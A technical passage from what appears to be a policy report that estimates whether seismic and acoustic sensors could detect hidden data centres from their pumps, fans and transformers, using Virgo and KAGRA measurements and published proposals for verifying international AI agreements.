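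In August 2022 Virgo staff stopped an air handler, stopped both water pumps 25 minutes later, and then restarted the machines in stages. The recorded temperature rose from 22.5 to 24.1 °C in just over an hour (Virgo logbook (2022)). A data centre at full load produces far more heat, so its operator could not leave the cooling off nearly as long. Staff were still tracing vibration sources in May 2026, when the vibration of one optical bench dropped as they switched off a laser's chiller, while a nearby bench showed no change (Virgo logbook (2026)).

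### What reduced the vibration

In *Comparison of the environment at Virgo and LIGO Hanford*, Schofield, Fiori and colleagues (2018) reported that a 13.5 Hz peak in the floor vibration at Virgo's north end building disappeared when the fans stopped. They thought 3 Hz springs under the fan cabinets would probably reduce such peaks to the background level, but warned that machines this slow often need two stages of isolation.

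Virgo's staff tried the springs during a long shutdown between 2020 and 2023. The fan and motor already stood on soft springs inside the cabinet, and the staff added damped 3 Hz springs under the whole cabinet. By the formula, the new springs alone should have cut a 13.5 Hz force about 19-fold. The team noticed no difference in the hall. They went on to make other changes:

| Change | Effect in the hall |
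|---|---|
| Freed a duct from a partition wall | None noticeable, though the wall shook less |
| Put fabric sleeves in the ducts | Less sound at 50–100 Hz and somewhat less floor vibration |
| Added damping layers to the cabinet and ducts | None measurable, though nearby rooms were quieter |
| Fitted a fan with backward-curved blades | Sound down about 20 dB at 1–10 Hz and 10 dB at 10–50 Hz; floor vibration halved at 7–70 Hz |
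| Isolated pumps, boilers and water pipes | Significantly less floor vibration, measured with the air handler off |

The team found out why the springs had done so little by disconnecting the ducts from the cabinet and covering the openings, first with plastic foil and then with wooden boards. The hall was as noisy as before with the foil, which lets low-pitched sound through, but much quieter with the boards. Most of the noise had therefore been travelling through the air in the ducts. Fiori and colleagues think the sound then shook scaffolding that stood on the hall floor, which would explain how a quieter fan halved the floor's vibration without any change to the fan's mounts.

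This result is only partly relevant to a buried plant. Virgo's seismometer was in the room that the ducts supplied, whereas a seismometer on the surface is separated from the halls by 200 m of rock, which airborne sound barely penetrates. The test also does not show that the springs failed to reduce the force on the ground, because they were installed first, when the sound in the ducts could have hidden any improvement.

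The results for the water system are more relevant because its pumps and boilers are closer to what a data centre would have. The staff put them on damped springs, added rubber joints between the pumps and pipes, and separated the pipes from the walls. An intermittent 47 Hz line from a boiler's fan disappeared from the hall floor. The pumps' lines at 47.9 and 95.8 Hz remained, even though the overall vibration fell.

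Part of the remaining vibration travelled through the water. When the team slowed a hot-water pump slightly, pressure fluctuations in the pipe and vibration of the hall floor both fell in the 30 to 40 Hz band. In another case, vibration from running chillers reached the building through standing water in unused pipes, and closing a valve reduced the floor's vibration between 65 and 80 Hz. Wear also mattered, since maintenance reduced a pump's spectral line by up to a factor of three.

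An earlier survey, *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment*, had already found signs that pipes might carry vibration. The chiller that produced Virgo's 24.2 Hz line stood on insulating springs, but the line was still clear at a seismometer in another building, 80 m from the one near the chiller. The west end building had two water pumps running at almost the same speed. Over about 20 m, the cold-water pump's line lost five sixths of its power, but the warm-water pump's line lost only about a tenth. Soil would have weakened two such similar frequencies by about the same amount, so the warm-water pump's vibration probably took a path that weakened it less, perhaps through the pump's pipes.

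In the reference plant, pipes connect the underground pumps to dry coolers on the surface. The pipes could carry some vibration to the surface, bypassing both the mounts and the rock, and shake the ground around the coolers. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a 25 Hz tone would remain after several hundred metres of pipe, with its bends and supports.

KAGRA's published measurements do not compare the same machine with and without mounts. But ordinary 3 Hz springs would cut a 400 N force at 20 Hz to about 9 N. That could by itself explain why the compressor was so hard to detect 35 m away, though Badaracco and colleagues suggest stiff rock or quieter machines. Machinery can still cause trouble at KAGRA. *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* describes a 700 Hz vibration in the frame of one of its vacuum chambers.

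### The effect on detection range

One of the reference plant's main pumps has a 150 kg rotor and exerts a force of about 150 N at 25 Hz. The table shows how far from the pump a seismometer on quiet ground could detect this 25 Hz vibration after a day of recording, under the same assumptions as the earlier range estimates.

| Share of the force that reaches the rock | High-Q rock | Low-Q rock |
|---|---|---|
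| All of it | 5.1 km | 2.1 km |
| 1/7 (5 Hz mounts and a stiff pipe) | 0.9 km | 0.7 km |
| 1/24 (5 Hz mounts alone) | 0.27 km | 0.24 km |
| 1/107 (two-stage mounts) | 0.06 km | 0.06 km |

A 24-fold reduction in force shortens the detection range about 19-fold where absorption is weak, but only about 9-fold where it is strong. With weak absorption, spreading causes almost all of the wave's decay, so the range shrinks nearly as much as the force. In low-Q rock, where absorption is strong, it removes about two thirds of the amplitude over the original 2.1 km. Moving the sensor closer avoids most of that loss, which partly offsets the weaker force.

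The pump is 200 m down, so with 5 Hz mounts a surface sensor would have to be within about 130 to 180 m of the point directly above it. Searching the same area would take roughly 250 to 800 times as many sensors as for an unisolated pump. With two-stage mounts that worked as calculated, no single sensor on the surface would detect the pump in a day. On noisy ground the mounts make no difference, because even the unisolated pump would be undetectable from the surface.

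A ventilation fan would remain detectable from farther away because it exerts more force and 5 Hz mounts reduce its 20 Hz tone only 15-fold. The mounts would cut its detection range from 10 km to about 1 km in high-Q rock and from 3.5 km to 0.7 km in low-Q rock.

Longer recordings could not make up for the vibration that the mounts remove. Sensitivity to a wandering tone improves only as the fourth root of recording time, so recovering a factor of 24 would take 24⁴ days, or about 900 years. An ideal array of 576 sensors could recover it in a day, provided that the tone matched at all of them and their noise was independent.

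## Telling a data centre from other machinery under an AI agreement

A sensor close enough to detect a buried ventilation fan records a spectral line near 20 Hz, but a fan ventilating a mine would produce much the same line. Under an agreement to limit AI computing, the line alone would not be enough to accuse a state of cheating. Inspectors would need some way to tell a hidden data centre from other places that run the same machines.

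### Hidden sites in proposals for AI agreements

Few proposals for verifying AI agreements consider the vibration of machinery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Five need no permission from the state under suspicion: satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. The paper notes that a state could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, but it does not suggest listening for the pumps.

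Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely mainly on monitoring chips and on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. To find hidden sites, they would also use satellite images, public information, suppliers' records and inspections, but they warn that a well-hidden site would be hard to find with these methods. Their detailed plan for measuring power applies to computers that a state has declared, and their discussion of hidden sites does not mention vibration.

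The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats large-scale computing as detectable because it needs so much physical equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident because they expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 MW, and link several of them to train one model. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards. They list geophysical intelligence only as a way to detect underground construction, and caution that it may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel or bunker.

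Splitting up a plant would also make its vibration harder to detect. Suppose an operator divided the reference plant's 100 MW among 17 sites, each with fan rotors a seventeenth as heavy. One ventilation fan would then exert a force of about 24 N. If the fan had no mounts, a sensor on quiet ground could detect it from 0.7 to 0.9 km away after a day of recording. If the fan had 5 Hz mounts, a sensor on the surface 200 m above would not detect it.

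A later paper, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), does consider operating machinery. It compared eight proposals and found that six include satellite surveillance, while only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical intelligence. In an appendix, Koopmanschap and Barten discuss seismic vibration from cooling compressors and fans, which they think could help with underground sites. They call the method "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" because the sensors must be near the target, and add that damping could defeat it. The range estimates for isolated machines support both points. They cite *MASINT* (2022), a primer from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The primer lists construction at underground facilities among the targets of geophysical sensors and notes that anything that vibrates or makes a sound could have a usable signature, but it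 does not distinguish confirmation from search.

The ban on nuclear tests is a limited precedent for detecting buried data centres, because an explosion is a far stronger seismic source than their machinery. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, the host raises the possibility of a data centre in a secret bunker, and the policy researcher Tim Fist cites seismic monitoring as a technology that made a treaty possible. A one-kiloton test in hard rock produces roughly the same waves as a magnitude 4 earthquake, which radiates some 60 billion joules. A fan that puts a microwatt into the rock would take about two billion years to radiate that much energy.

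### The hum of an underwater data centre

The closest treaty analysis of machine sound, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), concerns data centres on the seabed. It considers a cluster equivalent to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would draw 150 to 200 MW, and assumes 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each in about 35 m of water. Some pod designs use fans and others immerse the servers in liquid, but both need to convert power, so the paper bases its estimate on the transformers' hum at 100 or 120 Hz.

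They started from an industry figure for the sound of a transformer in air and converted it step by step:

| Step | Change | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer in air, A-weighted | – | 60–61 dB |
| Reverse the A-weighting at 100 Hz | +12 to 19 dB | 72–80 dB |
| Convert to underwater pressure | +61 to 62 dB | 133–142 dB |
| Subtract the loss through the hull | −15 to −25 dB | 108–127 dB |
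| Add the power of all the pods | +19 to 20 dB | 127–147 dB |

The conversion step is large because underwater levels are relative to 1 micropascal instead of 20, and because a sound wave of the same intensity has a higher pressure in water than in air. The transformer itself gets no louder. The final figure, at 1 m from the source, corresponds to only 0.04 to 4 milliwatts of sound. Teague and colleagues give it an uncertainty of 15 dB either way. The estimate assumes that the cable from shore carries alternating current. A direct-current cable, which they mention as a proven way to deliver this much power, might let an operator remove the tone or move it to another frequency.

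To estimate the range, they used a detection threshold of 75 dB, based on shipping noise in a band about 1 Hz wide. The tone can lose 52 to 72 dB before it falls below that threshold. They assumed a loss of 15 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres, which is between the 20 log₁₀ r of spherical spreading and the 10 log₁₀ r of cylindrical spreading. This gives a range of 3 to 60 km. They prefer a working range of 5 to 20 km because, in such shallow water, contact with the seabed removes more sound over long distances.

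The lower end of that working range looks optimistic, since the weakest source reaches only 3 km even without the extra loss. Coastal waters are also generally noisier than the deep-water site the noise figure comes from. Because the assumed loss grows by 15 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, a 15 dB error in the source level changes the estimated range tenfold. A day-long record corrected with a mains reference could in theory lower the threshold by almost 50 dB, but it would also bring out the hum of everything else on the same grid.

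A range of 5 to 20 km would generally put the sensors inside a state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from shore. Teague and colleagues suggest sonobuoys, floating listening devices that can work for up to eight hours and radio back their data. Two could locate a source by crossing their bearings. But ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. To tell a data centre from these, an analyst would need to examine the harmonics, check that the source stayed in one place and confirm that nobody had declared an installation there. Teague and colleagues point out that no single passive sensor can establish all this. They would confirm a suspicion with an underwater drone, whose sonar could image the cluster's 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed in a few passes.

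They rate sound as slightly more useful than heat for finding a working underwater cluster. A current of only 0.17 m/s would keep 200 MW from warming the sea surface by more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. The best chance of detection would come during construction, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings easier ways to cheat than underwater sites.

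### Why the range does not apply to rock

The 5 to 20 km estimate overlaps by coincidence with some of the ranges calculated for a 120 Hz tone in rock. In water, the tone loses 60 dB over 10 km by the formula above, and absorption at 100 Hz is negligible. A body wave in rock loses 80 dB to spreading over the same distance. Absorption removes another 16 dB in high-Q rock and about 180 dB in low-Q rock.

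A liquid-filled pod passes its vibration to the sea fairly efficiently, but a buried transformer stands in air. So little airborne sound enters rock that most of the vibration must leave through the transformer's feet, where mounts can block it. If the transformer exerts 40 N at 120 Hz and stands on 5 Hz mounts, the simple formula gives a transmitted force of less than 0.1 N. Even with a mains reference and a day of recording, a sensor on quiet ground would have to be within about 100 m of the transformer to detect it, which is half the plant's depth. Resonances inside the mounts might pass ten times as much force and extend the range to roughly 0.8 km.

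The best frequency to search for also depends on whether the sound travels through water or rock. Over a sandy seabed, 35 m of water is too shallow to trap sound below roughly 25 Hz, so the shaft-rate tone of a slow fan would leak into the seabed. In rock, lower tones travel farther than higher ones.

### Clues to what a facility does

Mines run ventilation fans and drainage pumps day and night. Waterworks have large pumps, hydroelectric plants have transformers and sometimes occupy caverns, and military bunkers need ventilation, chillers and generators. No published test appears to have measured whether analysts can tell such places apart by vibration alone. DARPA's programme came closest, but it also used other evidence.

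The number of machines might help at close range. The reference plant has about 70 small pumps turning 40 to 50 times a second, whereas a waterworks would more likely have a handful of big ones. An analyst who could separate 70 spectral lines in that band would have good reason to suspect a data centre. But nobody has shown that an outsider can count machines through rock. The small pumps stand in cabinets, and at Oak Ridge none of the seismometers detected even the reactor's indoor pool pumps. The plant's larger machines, six main pumps and four ventilation fans, could also belong to a mine.

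A steady load is easier to check, and it rules out sites that follow the working day. Analysts have already used the working-day pattern to recognise traffic in Texas and an industrial complex near Virgo. But many other sites also run steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten, who discuss the same problem with electricity records, list telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings, smelters, chip factories and paper mills. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to exclude because they are also halls of computers with constant cooling, and their pumps and fans may be the same as those in an AI data centre. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, and the largest can draw 500 MW.

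Changes in computing load could be more distinctive. The chips in a large training run work in step, so one failure can halt all of them. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day run by Meta on 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Each stop would weaken the transformers' hum at once and slow the fans later, as the water cooled, a pattern not expected from a waterworks.

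This idea is untested, and an operator could defeat it by running meaningless calculations on idle chips. A transformer's core also hums just as loudly when the load falls, which could hide the change. The Oak Ridge researchers could tell from vibration whether the reactor was running, but only from close by.

A facility's response to the weather is a weaker clue. On hot days a data centre's outdoor fans speed up, but its main pumps may not. An office building differs because it needs more cooling as the temperature rises. However, a reactor or a chemical plant could show the same pattern as a data centre, and a plant cooled by a river might hardly respond to the weather. Nobody has tried to classify facilities this way.

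Of these clues, location has been demonstrated best. Researchers have measured the direction of steady tones in Bavaria and tracked work at a coal face from the surface, but those sources were much stronger than a data centre's pumps, and the recordings covered only a few hertz. A pump's tone coming from 200 m below a hill with no known mine would be a reason to investigate the hill. However, depth, which would distinguish a buried pump from one at a farm above it, is harder to measure.

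An unexplained tone is only a reason to ask questions, because an undeclared source isn't suspicious unless someone has good records of all the declared ones. An AI agreement would probably require states to declare chips and data centres, not waterworks or command bunkers. Even ordinary data centres are poorly mapped. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that many data centres are below 100 MW, and that these are less likely to be reported and could add up to a lot of computing.

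### Searching, checking and monitoring

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how an agreement would use the sensors. For the two uses from outside, the table assumes quiet ground, a day of recording and a ventilation fan as the target.

| Use | Access needed | Sensor spacing | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a country | Land throughout the country | 1.2–1.7 km for a fan on 5 Hz mounts, 6–17 km for one without mounts | Tens of thousands of innocent machines per million km² |
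| Checking a suspected site from outside | Land within a few kilometres | About 75 m, in an array | A few machines, which a team could visit |
| Agreed sensors at a declared or closed site | The halls and machine rooms | One per machine or room | Drainage, ventilation and maintenance, which the operator can explain |

Searching a country of a million square kilometres with sensors that each have a range of 1 km would take more than 300,000 sensors. At the density assumed earlier, one comparable innocent machine per 25 km², the search area would also contain 40,000 such machines. A method that correctly dismissed 99% of them would still leave 400 sites to inspect for each hidden data centre, and no existing method has demonstrated close to that accuracy on unfamiliar sites. Random noise and repeat detections would add to the work.

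A search that found nothing would not be reassuring either. Two-stage mounts could hide a main pump from any single surface sensor, and much of any country is too noisy for sensors to achieve the ranges in the table. States would learn more if they first narrowed the search using satellite images and data on chip sales.

**Checking a suspected site.** Once other evidence points to a particular hill, a team can concentrate its sensors there. An array of 100 sensors, 75 m apart, would fit in a square about 700 m across. With ideal gain, it would extend the detection range for a fan on 5 Hz mounts from 0.7–1 km to about 3–8 km. Uneven rock would reduce that range, so the team would want to place the array as close to the site as the state allowed. At the same density of machines as before, a circle with a radius of 3 to 8 km would contain between one and eight unrelated machines. The team could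 record next to each of these and remove its lines from the list.

The area to check could still be large. Wasil and colleagues point to the nuclear test-ban treaty, which would allow an on-site inspection to cover up to 1,000 km². Covering that area with single sensors, each with a range of 1 km, would take at least 320 of them. The state would also see the inspectors arrive and could switch the computers off until they left. That would at least stop the cheating for a while, and if an earlier recording existed, the sudden disappearance of several lines would be useful evidence.

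A positive result would show that machinery was running underground, not that it was cooling AI chips. It could support a request for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to investigate a suspected violation. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. If inspectors had no right to enter, the suspected state could say the machinery belonged to a military bunker and refuse to say more.

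**Monitoring an agreed site.** Sensors inside a facility avoid most of these problems. Inspectors can attach them directly to the machines, on the near side of the mounts, and ask the operator to run each machine in turn, as at Oak Ridge.

Vibration and sound monitoring is most useful at a data centre that a state has agreed to close. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which hardware that cannot be verified in other ways is powered off and continuously checked to ensure it stays off. A hall of computers drawing 100 MW would overheat quickly without cooling, so stopped pumps would be good evidence that it was not running at full power. Some machines would still operate, such as drainage pumps and a ventilation fan for the staff. Inspectors could record these when the site closed and investigate any new spectral line that lasted more than a few minutes. A smaller group of computers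 might need so little cooling that it could run without the main pumps, so the sensors would not prove that every chip was off.

Electricity meters and cameras, which Baker and colleagues propose for declared sites, would give more direct evidence than vibration sensors. But the sensors would be a cheap check on the meters, because an operator who secretly brought in another power cable would still have to run cooling equipment, which vibrates. The sensors would also reveal little about the models or code, which states are likely to want to keep secret. Like the meters, they would need protection against tampering.

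At a declared site that keeps running, vibration is less informative. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a building's design and inspecting it during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Sensors could support that check by revealing pumps not on the plans. However, the declared machines would already produce more than a hundred lines, and an operator could put the undeclared pumps on better mounts.
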